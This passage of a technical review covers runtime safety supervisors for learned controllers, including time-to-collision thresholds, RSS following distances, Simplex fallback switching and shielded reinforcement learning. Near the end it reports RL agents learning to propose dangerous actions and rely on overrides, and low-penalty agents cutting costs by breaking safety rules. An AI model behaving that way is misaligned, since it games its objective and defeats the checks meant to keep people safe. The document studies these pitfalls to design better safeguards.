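Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) set the thresholds in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*. They started from risk levels in three older works: a thesis on urban and suburban intersections, a study of right turns followed by U-turns for the Florida Department of Transportation, and a paper on planning manoeuvres for automated cars. They then tuned the levels to avoid collisions with as few needless interventions as possible. Neither paper reports how many settings they tried or which driving they tuned on, so an engineer with a heavier vehicle or a different road has no tuning procedure to follow.

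Published studies use different time-to-collision thresholds, so they do not settle which value to choose. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* reports thresholds between one and three seconds in existing studies, and uses 0.75 seconds for automated cars and 1.5 seconds for human drivers. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses two seconds, but builds the threshold into the reward.

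In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), human drivers' mean headway on highways was 1.42 seconds, and 1.6 seconds corresponded to the 75th percentile of the fitted model. With a threshold of 1.6 seconds, a policy that copied typical human following distances would make the supervisor brake needlessly most of the time. The policy of Kuutti and colleagues avoids this by targeting 2.0 seconds, which leaves a margin of 12 metres at 30 m/s before the first rule fires. The threshold suits that target but would need revision if someone retrained the policy to follow more closely.

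### Checking the thresholds against braking distance

An engineer can check such thresholds without a simulator by calculating whether the car can still avoid a collision when the first rule fires. The calculation below is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's test conditions. The lead car drove at 17 to 40 m/s, and the coefficient of friction between tyres and road ranged from 0.4, which is typical of a slippery road, to 1.0.

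Suppose a car at 40 m/s approaches a lead car holding a steady 17 m/s, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The paper gives no range for the follower's speed, but a car has to reach about 40 m/s to keep up with a leader going that fast.

On a level road, friction limits deceleration to the coefficient multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, *g*, which is 9.81 m/s². Here the limit is 0.4 × 9.81, or 3.92 m/s². The car does not have to stop. It only has to lose the 23 m/s by which it exceeds the lead car's speed. Under constant braking, the closing speed falls steadily from 23 m/s to zero, so its average is half of 23. The time this takes is 23 ÷ 3.92, and the product of average closing speed and time is the distance by which the gap shrinks:

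gap needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 23² ÷ (2 × 3.92) = 67 metres

The headway rule fires at a gap of 1.6 × 40 = 64 metres. By then even full braking is too late, and the rule sets the brake to only 0.2. The time-to-collision rule fires later, at about 57 metres. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* solves the same relation for the deceleration a car needs at a given gap. At 64 metres that is 4.1 m/s², more than the road can provide.

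With full braking from 64 metres, the car would hit the lead car at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. The gradual schedule makes the impact harder, but how much harder depends on how a braking value translates into deceleration, which the paper does not specify. Suppose a braking value of 1 means a deceleration of 1 *g*, the road limits deceleration to 0.4 *g*, and the policy applies neither throttle nor brake. The schedule then reaches the road's limit at a gap of about 45 metres, and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 8 m/s. If a braking value of 0.2 instead means one fifth of the road's available grip, the relative speed at impact is about 14 m/s.

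On a dry road with friction at 1.0, the first of these calculations ends with the follower matching the lead car's speed about 12 metres behind it. The rule therefore works on one road and fails on the other, and the supervisor cannot distinguish them because friction is not one of its inputs.

The example is extreme. A policy that had already begun to brake would avoid the collision, and the closing speed of 23 m/s is higher than any in the published results. The largest in the 2021 test drives was 13.9 m/s. But the supervisor is meant to handle policies that behave unexpectedly, and its rules do not prevent the car from reaching this state.

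Raising the threshold is the simplest repair, but a threshold safe enough for this one situation would make the supervisor brake for small deviations from good driving on every road. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car gets another 11.5 metres closer to the lead car, and the gap it needs grows to 79 metres. That is a headway of 1.97 seconds, almost exactly the policy's target.

### Allowing for a lead car that brakes

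The calculation of 79 metres still optimistically assumes that the lead car keeps its speed. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes variants of time to collision that drop this assumption, for instance by assuming that each car's present acceleration continues or that the lead car makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives a following distance from the dangerous case. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

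The derivation compares where the two cars stop. The follower travels at speed *v* and the leader at speed *w*. The leader brakes at its maximum deceleration, *c*, and stops after a distance of *w*²/(2*c*).

The follower first loses a response time *r*, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. In that time it covers *vr* + ½*ar*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *ar*. It then brakes at *b*, the weakest deceleration it can count on, and needs another (*v* + *ar*)²/2*b* to stop. The cars do not touch if the initial gap exceeds the difference between the two distances:

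safe gap = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c*

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The response time is necessary because no car could follow a rule that required instant braking (*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022). The acceleration term accounts for the worst command the policy could give before the brakes respond.

The table applies the formula to the car at 40 m/s behind the one at 17 m/s, again with friction at 0.4.

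| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Leader holds its speed, brakes respond at once | 67 m |
| Leader holds its speed, half a second of delay | 79 m |
| Leader brakes to a stop at the friction limit, half a second of delay | 187 m |
| The same, and the follower accelerates at 0.3 *g* during the delay | 203 m |

The third figure is almost three times the 64 metres at which the headway rule fires, and is a headway of 4.7 seconds. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

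However, a worst-case rule is sometimes less cautious than the headway rule. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally well, their braking distances cancel out. With half a second of delay and no acceleration during it, the safe gap is 15 metres, while the headway rule triggers at 48 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the gap set by a fixed headway grows in proportion to speed, so no single headway can fit both situations.

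Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much the answer depends on the brakes and the road. In their example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the follower may accelerate at 0.3 *g* during a half-second response time. The table shows four of the 42 combinations they calculated, each with the worst case in its range.

| Follower can brake at | Leader can brake at | Safe gap |
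|---|---|---|
| 1 *g* or more | up to 0.3 *g* | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 70.3 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 695.3 m |

At this speed the 1.6-second rule fires at 40 metres in every row. That happens to match the second row, which describes two ordinary cars on a good road. For a follower on ice, in the last row, the threshold is too short by a factor of 17. (Even in the second row the two rules respond differently: RSS requires braking at the full guaranteed rate once the gap is too short, and the headway rule starts at 0.2.)

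A single worst-case following distance for all roads would therefore be close to a kilometre, which Koopman and colleagues think other road users would not tolerate on a warm summer day. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "possible ice on a slope", each with its own worst-case gap. The supervisor must then identify which set applies. If it classifies ice as dry road, the proof no longer applies, so the method moves the uncertainty into that classification. Koopman and colleagues advise splitting a set only where the car can observe the difference and the split allows a substantially shorter gap in common conditions.

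Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. It compares only the final resting positions, but a follower with much better brakes can hit the leader before either car stops. For example, a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 0.8 *g* needs 57 metres to stop, and a leader at 20 m/s that brakes at 0.4 *g* needs 51. With no response delay, the formula gives a safe gap of about 6 metres. But the follower stays faster than the leader for the first 2.5 seconds and would gain nearly 13 metres, so it hits the leader while both are still moving. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the leader can brake harder than the follower. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case and use whichever gap is longer.

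A rule derived from physics still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high value covers more situations but makes driving extremely defensive. With an infinite value, the following car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. The researchers want regulators to set these numbers, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

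Unlike "1.6 seconds", each of these numbers describes something an engineer can measure or look up, such as the stopping distance of a particular car on wet asphalt. A proof can also use them as assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same following distance, and the proof holds as long as the assumed limits do. The five-rule driving guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a stopping-distance margin in its collision rule.

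### What the rules did in simulation

The 2019 tests ran the supervisor on an already trained policy, a small neural network that had learned to imitate the simulator's built-in driver. Its designers had deliberately left it weak. Without the supervisor, it crashed six times in ten hours of driving. It handled ordinary traffic, but when the lead car braked in an emergency, it began to slow down and then accelerated into the car ahead.

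With the rules on, the car did not crash in ten hours of driving. The supervisor overrode 360 actions, totalling 14.4 seconds. The car still came within 7.3 metres of the lead car, at a minimum headway of 0.78 seconds. After further training on examples from these interventions, the network needed 198 overrides in another ten hours.

A larger network triggered no interventions, which Kuutti and colleagues took as evidence that the rules do not interfere needlessly. This is weak evidence, because that network's headway never fell below 1.74 seconds and so never reached the first threshold. Nobody counted how many of the 360 overrides of the small network were necessary.

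The results also provide almost no evidence about the time-to-collision rule. That rule requires more braking than the headway rule only when the closing speed exceeds the lead car's speed. The lead car never drove slower than 17 m/s, and the largest closing speed in the supervised run was 13.5 m/s, so the headway rule set the minimum braking in all 360 overrides. A supervisor reused in a city, where cars stop at lights and in queues, would depend on thresholds that this run never tested.

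In the 2021 work, the supervisor was active while a reinforcement learning agent trained for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each. The lead car changed speed gently most of the time and braked hard about once an hour. To save time, the agent trained in a neural network that imitated the driving simulator, but the final tests used the simulator itself. The agent had no collisions during training with the rules, compared with 30 without them.

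Kuutti and colleagues also subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every time step in which the agent breached a rule. The best episodes earned about 7,500 points over 7,500 time steps, so the penalty was roughly a tenth of the reward for a good step. The agent with this penalty reached the top reward sooner than either an agent with the rules but no penalty or an agent without rules. All three ended at the same level. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the differences in speed could be partly luck.

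For the final tests, the researchers switched the rules off to see what each policy had learned. Each policy drove 120 runs of up to five minutes. The small networks were again poor learners by design.

| Policy | Collisions in 120 runs | Shortest headway | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, trained without rules | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Large network, trained with rules | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
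| Small network, trained without rules | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small network, trained with rules | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The small network never learned to drive without the rules. With them, it learned to avoid every collision, though it sometimes followed dangerously closely. The benefit for the large network is doubtful. The paper emphasises that the minimum headway was longer after training with the rules, but the smallest gap in metres was shorter, and neither version crashed.

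The researchers then let a second learning agent control the lead car and rewarded it for shortening the headway. Neither large network collided, even at lower speeds than in training. The small network trained with the rules also avoided collisions but let the lead car get closer, and the one trained without them kept crashing. The collision-free results do not rule out failures too rare to appear in so few hours of testing.

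Both papers simulated all their driving, and the 2019 paper leaves the effect of faulty measurements to future work. On a real car, a sensor that overestimated the gap by ten per cent would keep the first rule from triggering until the true headway had fallen to 1.45 seconds. On the slippery road in the earlier example, the car would be 58 metres from the lead car when the supervisor first applied the brake.

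## Deciding what happens when a rule fires

When a monitor rejects an action, the machine still needs a command, so the designer has to choose a replacement. The usual options are a fixed safe action, the permitted action nearest to the rejected one, a backup controller, and a stop followed by a call for a human. The choice affects how much of the task the machine can still complete after an intervention and how early the monitor has to fire.

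### Four kinds of fallback

A fixed action is the easiest fallback to write and test, but it works only while that action is enough to prevent the harm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a simulated artificial pancreas doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The controller cannot remove insulin after an overdose; it can only switch off the pump. The monitor therefore has to predict whether a dose would make glucose fall below 4 even with the pump switched off afterwards, and block any dose that would. This fallback does not protect against high glucose, which needs more insulin.

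A supervisor that substitutes the nearest permitted action changes the policy's command only as much as the rules require. If the policy outputs 60 per cent throttle and the rules allow at most 20, the supervisor reduces it to 20 and leaves the steering to the policy. Finding the nearest permitted action requires a description of the whole permitted set, whereas a supervisor with a fixed fallback only needs to check whether the proposed action is permitted. The corrected command lies on the edge of the permitted set, so any safety margin has to be built into the limits.

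A backup controller can carry out a multi-step recovery, such as the F-16 system's roll and pull-up. Someone has to build and check this controller, and decide when it takes over and when it gives control back.

A human can deal with situations that no rule covers. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for robots that can allow a proposed action, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. While an action is running, the supervisor can also pause it, stop it, undo it or hand over control. The simulated trials provide little evidence of how well such a supervisor would detect violations, because the researchers set the monitor's chance of detecting one, at 60 per cent on average.

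People also need time to respond. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to look up and understand the situation. Qin and colleagues point out that physical tasks often cannot pause safely. A robot arm that freezes while tilting an open jar of caustic soda keeps pouring. Calling a human therefore works best as a second step, after an automatic fallback has brought the machine to a state where it can wait.

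### Switching while the backup can still help

In the Simplex architecture, the trusted backup can protect the machine only if it takes over early enough. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the machine out of every forbidden state from then on. The recoverable states are usually only part of the safe set, because they depend on what the backup can do. For example, a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop in time but still able to swerve around it. If its backup can only brake, that state is in the safe set but not recoverable.

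Phan and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated rover that a reinforcement learning policy steers between obstacles. Every tenth of a second, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an acceleration.
2. The supervisor simulates the rover for one time step under that acceleration.
3. It checks whether the resulting state is recoverable, meaning that the rover could still brake to a stop at least 20 cm from any obstacle.
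4. If so, the rover carries out the proposal. If not, the supervisor discards it and the backup takes over at once.

The backup always starts from a recoverable state, because the supervisor checked that state one step earlier, before letting the rover enter it. This is guaranteed only if the rover starts in a recoverable state and the simulation matches the real rover.

The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 20 cm to stop from full speed. Adding the 20 cm clearance and 1 cm for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams gives 41 cm. Suppose the rover drives straight at an obstacle at full speed, covering 8 cm per time step, and reads distances of 50, 42, 34 and 26 cm. The table uses the paper's parameters to compare three conditions a programmer might write.

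| The policy keeps control as long as | Distance when the backup takes over | Distance after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| the next state is recoverable | 42 cm | 22 cm |
| the present state is recoverable | 34 cm | 14 cm |
| the next state is at least 21 cm from the obstacle | 26 cm | 6 cm |

Only the first condition preserves the clearance. Under the second, the supervisor detects the problem one step too late, and the third does not account for braking distance.

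The third condition can still fail when the supervisor looks further ahead. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state machine: a start, a dead end and a crash. The dead end breaks no rule, so a supervisor that looks one step ahead lets the policy enter it, and from there both controllers lead to the crash. A supervisor that looks ten steps ahead fails in the same way if the dead end is longer than ten steps.

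*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a method that needs less computation because it doesn't simulate the proposal. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one time step, and the backup takes over whenever the machine leaves the smaller region. For the rover at full speed, the margin is 8 cm and the backup takes over below 49 cm, even if the policy has just proposed to brake.

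The machine also has to stay safe between checks. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor for a voltage controller trained by reinforcement learning for a small electricity grid. The supervisor switches away from this controller if the proposed command could lead to a forbidden state at any time during the next control period, or to a state the grid can't recover from at the end of that period. Without the first test, the voltage could exceed its limit and return to normal between two checks.

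Some designs need to look two periods ahead. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots such as drones, the supervisor periodically checks whether any possible command, not just the proposed one, could take the drone out of the region where the backup can keep it. The supervisor has to switch to the backup even if the drone could not leave that region until the second period, because by the next check the drone might already be at the boundary, with no time left for the backup to act.

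These schemes all depend on knowing what the backup can handle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) apply Simplex to a parcel robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement. They warn that a proof about the backup often holds only in part of the state space, for example where a simplified model of the robot is accurate, so the supervisor has to switch to the backup before the robot leaves that part. They add that a stable controller, which returns the robot to its path after a disturbance, can still let it swing into an obstacle on the way.

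Proving in advance that a backup is safe may be impractical if the backup is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks while the machine runs. This lets designers use a neural network as the backup, but it moves work from the design stage to run time, when there is least time for it.

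Insisting on recoverable states can also make a supervisor too cautious. In another example by Miller and colleagues, the policy would enter a state and return safely, but the backup would crash from there, so the supervisor never lets the policy enter it. In 100 randomised runs of their car-following simulation, a switch based on recoverable states let the untrusted controller drive 19.5 per cent of the time. A switch that they trained by reinforcement learning raised this to 65.3 per cent, and neither version had a safety violation. However, the trained switch is a neural network, so nobody can read its conditions as rules, and 100 runs without a violation are weak evidence about rare failures.

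### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. That may suit a laboratory test, but a delivery robot with this design would need a technician to visit after every intervention.

Returning control to the policy automatically needs a stricter condition than the one that triggered the switch to the backup. If both used the same threshold, the backup would turn the rover away from the obstacle only until the policy's next command just passed the check. The policy would then steer back towards the obstacle and fail the check again, so the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Jäger and colleagues note that rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

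Phan and colleagues return control to the rover's policy only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. That distance is the 41 cm from before plus the 40 cm the rover can travel in five time steps at full speed. The policy therefore keeps control for at least half a second after each return.

There are other ways to create the gap:

- For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues simulate the policy and the patient for a short time and return control only if no new switch occurs.
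- Damare and colleagues require the grid's safety margin to be large compared with how fast it is changing.
- Jäger and colleagues set a minimum time that the backup must stay in charge.

These conditions don't have to be exact for the machine to stay safe, because the supervisor keeps checking every command after control returns to the agent. They mainly determine how long the backup stays in control. Damare and colleagues could have guaranteed a minimum number of steps without another switch, but decided against it because the backup might then keep control longer than necessary. *SOTER* lets the programmer choose the size of the gap, but warns that a wide gap keeps the backup in control more of the time and a narrow one causes more switching.

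The backup must also be able to reach the state where it can hand back control. A rover that only brakes stops about 22 cm from the obstacle, so it would never get the 81 cm reading it needs to hand back control. Phan and colleagues' backup therefore brakes, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives until it has enough room. If it comes too close to something else on the way, it brakes and starts again.

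The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs and controlled the rover for a total of 70,974 time steps, an average of nearly 16 seconds per affected run. Braking from full speed takes only half a second, so the rover probably spent most of that time looking for open ground. A designer who wants shorter interventions should start with that part of the backup.

### Five driving rules and the nearest permitted command

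When a rule fires, the driving guard built by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues substitutes the nearest permitted action. It corrects the commands of TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives a simulated car using cameras, lidar and radar. The network learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the guard leaves its weights unchanged. The results therefore do not show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would respond to the guard, especially one trained alongside it.

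Each command consists of two numbers. One runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the other sets the steering. Every rule limits one of the two numbers.

| Rule | Number it limits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Throttle and brake | Blocks the throttle if an obstacle lies on the planned path and is not clearly pulling away; brakes if the gap is too short |
| Speed limit | Throttle and brake | Reduces the throttle and, if necessary, brakes gently |
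| Red light | Throttle and brake | Brings the car to a stop when it can no longer continue safely |
| Pedestrian | Throttle and brake | Slows the car early for anyone in its path or about to enter it |
| Steering | Steering | Narrows the permitted range as speed rises |

The collision rule uses a stopping-distance margin like the one in the previous section. The red-light rule works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, and compares it with the present speed:

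safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the line)

limit = (safe speed − present speed) ÷ scaling speed

The guard clips the result to the range −1 to 1. In an invented example, the line is 18 metres away, the car can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the scaling speed is 5 m/s. The safe speed is √144, or 12 m/s. A car travelling at 14 m/s gets a limit of −0.4, so it must apply at least 40 per cent braking. At 10 m/s the limit is 0.4, so the car may still use up to 40 per cent throttle.

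The guard also weakens the red-light limit when the network has low confidence in its reading of the light. This avoids emergency stops for lights that turn out to be green, but it also weakens braking for real red lights that the cameras capture poorly.

The steering limit shrinks with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the limit to a quarter, until it reaches a fixed minimum.

The guard combines the rules by finding the permitted command closest to the proposed one, a step called projection. For example, the network might propose 0.6 for throttle and 0.3 for steering. If the speed rule allows at most 0.2 throttle, the red-light rule requires −0.4 or lower, and the steering limit is 0.2, the car receives −0.4 throttle and 0.2 steering. Since each rule limits only one number, the guard could find the closest permitted command by cutting each number back to its strictest limit.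 The paper instead uses a general optimisation method, which would also work for rules that link the two numbers.

None of this guard's five rules limits braking and steering together, although both use the same tyre grip. A command that combines hard braking with the largest permitted steering angle can therefore satisfy every rule and still make the car skid.

### Which obstacles count

The guard designed by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues draws a corridor around the path that the network plans to follow and reacts only to obstacles inside it. They rejected a simpler rule that reacts to anything inside a fixed box in front of the car, because it brakes needlessly for cars parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends.

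The guard narrows the corridor when the planned path swings out to one side for a sustained stretch, because such a path suggests that the network is driving around something. Without this adjustment, the guard could hold the car behind a stopped vehicle indefinitely.

Two detectors look for obstacles in the corridor. One uses the cameras to recognise objects and the radar to measure their speed. The other uses radar alone and reacts to any solid object, so it can detect an animal or debris that the network never learned to recognise. The stricter of their two limits applies. In one test scene, the network accelerated towards a painted wall that it mistook for open road, and the guard prevented the collision.

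The corridor makes the guard less independent of the network. A traditional supervisor needs only the current state and the proposed action, but this one also relies on the network's planned path. If the plan passes beside a pedestrian and the car then drifts off it, the pedestrian may be outside the corridor until it is too late to brake. A badly planned swerve can also narrow the corridor just when a wide one would help. The separate pedestrian rule covers part of this gap, but only the collision rule applies to a parked lorry. Anyone copying the design should test how closely the car follows its own plan.

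### When rules conflict

The supervisor can always settle conflicts between these five rules by applying the strictest limit, as with the two car-following rules, because full braking satisfies every rule for throttle and brake.

This stops working when a rule sets a minimum. Suppose a sixth rule forbids the car from stopping on a railway crossing and requires a throttle of at least 0.2. If a traffic light just beyond the crossing turns red, the red-light rule may require −0.4 or lower. No command satisfies both rules, and neither limit is stricter because one is a minimum and the other is a maximum.

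The designer then has to rank the rules in advance. Here the crossing rule would probably come first, since a train is more dangerous than most cross traffic. But the car should still brake for a pedestrian just beyond the tracks if it has room to stop clear of the tracks, so even this small case needs more than a fixed order. It is often better to avoid the conflict with a rule that fires earlier and keeps the car from entering the crossing until there is space on the other side.

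### What the driving guard changed

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard mainly on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the network's training, while the other changes their appearance and arrangement. Bench2Drive, a second benchmark, contains situations the network already handles well. The success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly, and the driving score measures progress along the route with deductions for each infraction.

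| Routes | Success without guard | Success with guard | Driving score without guard | Driving score with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

The guard helped on unfamiliar routes and did harm on the others. On Bench2Drive, the share of failed routes rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent, although the loss looks small as a percentage. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues expected some loss because the guard can only restrict commands, and a restriction can only reduce progress on a route that the network would have driven well. Someone deciding whether to install such a guard needs to know how often the car will meet unfamiliar hazards, which the benchmarks do not show.

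The types of infraction show where the gains and losses came from.

| Share of routes with | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts also rose, by five to eight percentage points. The car avoided collisions by driving more slowly or stopping. The driving score penalises delays as well as crashes, so it hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes. The success rate must not count most minimum-speed infractions as failures, because 92 per cent of routes contain one and the rate could not otherwise exceed 8 per cent.

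These percentages are based on few collisions. Each set of 100 routes was run three times, and the percentages match whole numbers of runs out of 300. If they were calculated that way, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 runs to nine and vehicle collisions from 14 to ten. Chance could account for the drop in vehicle collisions and perhaps part of the drop in pedestrian collisions. It is less likely to explain the drop in collisions with fixed parts of the scene, from 45 runs to 23.

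The comparison on Fail2Drive also has a weakness, because Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the scores without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They used the same network weights and test protocol, and attribute every difference to the guard. But a different computer or ordinary variation between runs could also shift the scores, and only running both versions on the same system would rule this out. A one-point shift would matter little for the gain on unfamiliar routes, but it could erase the one-point loss in success on familiar ones.

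### When stopping is dangerous

In one test scene, the network plans a route into the oncoming lane and the guard stops the car. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe this as a case where no permitted command remains. Their formulas always permit full braking, so this must mean that no permitted command would keep the car moving. The guard only limits the commands it receives and cannot plan a better route, so the car waits until the benchmark's time runs out.

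They argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as entirely different outcomes. This is reasonable when the car stops in its own lane on a quiet street. But a car that stops after crossing the centre line is in the path of oncoming traffic, and the published results do not separate such stops from harmless ones.

Other machines cannot stop. An aeroplane has to keep flying, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. For each fallback, the designer can ask what would happen if the machine stayed in the resulting state for several minutes. If an accident would follow, the fallback has to continue until the machine reaches a place where it can wait. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder, a drone might fly to a landing site, and a robot arm might set the jar upright on the table.

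A fallback that sends the machine to a waiting place has to start earlier than a simple stop, because a state is recoverable only if the machine can still get there. For example, a drone flying at 10 m/s takes 200 seconds to reach a landing site two kilometres away. The battery rule therefore has to fire while more than 200 seconds of charge remain, and earlier still in a headwind. The drone also needs enough charge to reach another site if the first is occupied.

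A moving fallback can run into new hazards, so it needs monitoring too. The rover's backup, for example, checks its own path at every step and brakes again if necessary. A car pulling over needs similar checks for cyclists and for vehicles in the next lane. If the shoulder is blocked, the car may have to stop in its lane with the hazard lights on as a last resort, even though this exposes it to traffic from behind. Once it has stopped, it can call for a human.

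## Training the agent with the supervisor running

When an agent trains with a supervisor running, the supervisor replaces some of the agent's actions before they are carried out. The training program then has to attribute the result to either the action the agent proposed or the one that replaced it. A poor choice can teach the agent to propose dangerous actions and rely on the supervisor to replace them.

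### What an override does to learning

Suppose a robot close to a wall can accelerate or brake, and earns +1 for every time step without a crash. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's value, starting at 0. After each step, the training program moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Full learning algorithms also include the rewards expected later, which this example leaves out.

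Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate towards a wall, the supervisor brakes instead, and the robot receives a reward of +1. If the program stores that reward under "accelerate" and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of accelerating rises from 0 to 0.5. A second identical step raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. The value of braking stays at 0 because the agent never proposed it. The agent now prefers to accelerate, and it will crash if someone switches the supervisor off.

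While the supervisor is running, though, the estimate is correct, because proposing "accelerate" leads to braking and a reward. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the supervisor and the environment together behave like a single environment. Algorithms guaranteed to settle on a good policy without a supervisor will therefore also do so with one, provided the supervisor's rules stay fixed during training. That policy may still be unsafe without the supervisor.

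Overrides also change which actions the agent experiences. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fixed fallback action becomes over-represented in training. Substituting the nearest permitted action concentrates experience at the edge of the permitted set. Substituting a random permitted action spreads experience more evenly, but the agent makes less use of what it has already learned.

### The remedies and what they cost

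The table shows the two values after one step under different remedies, with an invented penalty of 2 points for each intervention.

| How the program handles the step | Value of "accelerate" | Value of "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the proposed action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credits the executed action | 0 | 0.5 |
| Credits the proposed action, minus the penalty | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stores both of the previous two records | −0.5 | 0.5 |
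| Lets the agent choose only "brake" | 0 | 0.5 |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action. This credits braking correctly, but the agent learns nothing about accelerating. If the robot instead lost a point at every step until it reached a goal, the value of braking would fall to −0.5 while the value of accelerating stayed at 0, so the agent would keep proposing to accelerate.

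This remedy also does not suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), rely on the assumption that the current policy chose the actions they learn from. Crediting the supervisor's action breaks this assumption. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that another controller chose, so Krasowski and colleagues expect the remedy to suit them better.

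A penalty for interventions works with both types, but the designer has to choose its size. With a penalty of 0.001 in the example, the value of accelerating would approach 0.999 and the value of braking could reach 1, a difference that noise in training can easily hide. A large penalty also teaches the agent to avoid safe actions that the supervisor blocks needlessly. For supervisors that substitute the nearest permitted action, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction, so that a slight change to the steering receives a smaller penalty than an emergency stop.

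Storing both records combines their benefits, but one record still credits an action the policy did not choose. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues simulates the rejected action and adds the predicted result to the training data. The agent can then learn, without crashing, that accelerating leads to a crash. The supervisor must be able to predict rewards as well as states, and so far the method works only with off-policy algorithms.

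Giving the agent a list of permitted actions avoids the credit problem, because the agent chooses the action that the robot carries out. But the training program must apply the same list when it estimates later rewards. Many algorithms estimate a state's value from its best available action. If the permitted actions there are worth −1 and a forbidden one still has its starting value of 0, the program will overestimate the state's value unless it ignores the forbidden action. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an agent can't learn properly if the supervisor can verify only one or a few actions in time to list them.

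In experiments on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, every method kept the system safe. Across five learning algorithms, replacing unsafe actions outright worked better on average than substituting the nearest permitted action or limiting the agent to permitted actions beforehand. Penalizing the agent when the supervisor intervened improved training further.

### Permitted-action lists against later overrides

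*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) made a different comparison. Agents that trained with a list of permitted actions got better results than agents that trained without a supervisor and had an override added afterwards. The supervisors were computed from models, but the question of when to switch a supervisor on is the same for hand-written ones.

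The researchers trained agents on five simulated tasks, including keeping a ball bouncing, regulating a voltage and following another car. They repeated each training session ten times and tested every resulting agent in 1,000 runs. Agents that trained without a supervisor received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations. Higher penalties made these agents safer but never guaranteed safety. Those with low penalties achieved the lowest costs of all the agents, but they did so by breaking the safety rules.

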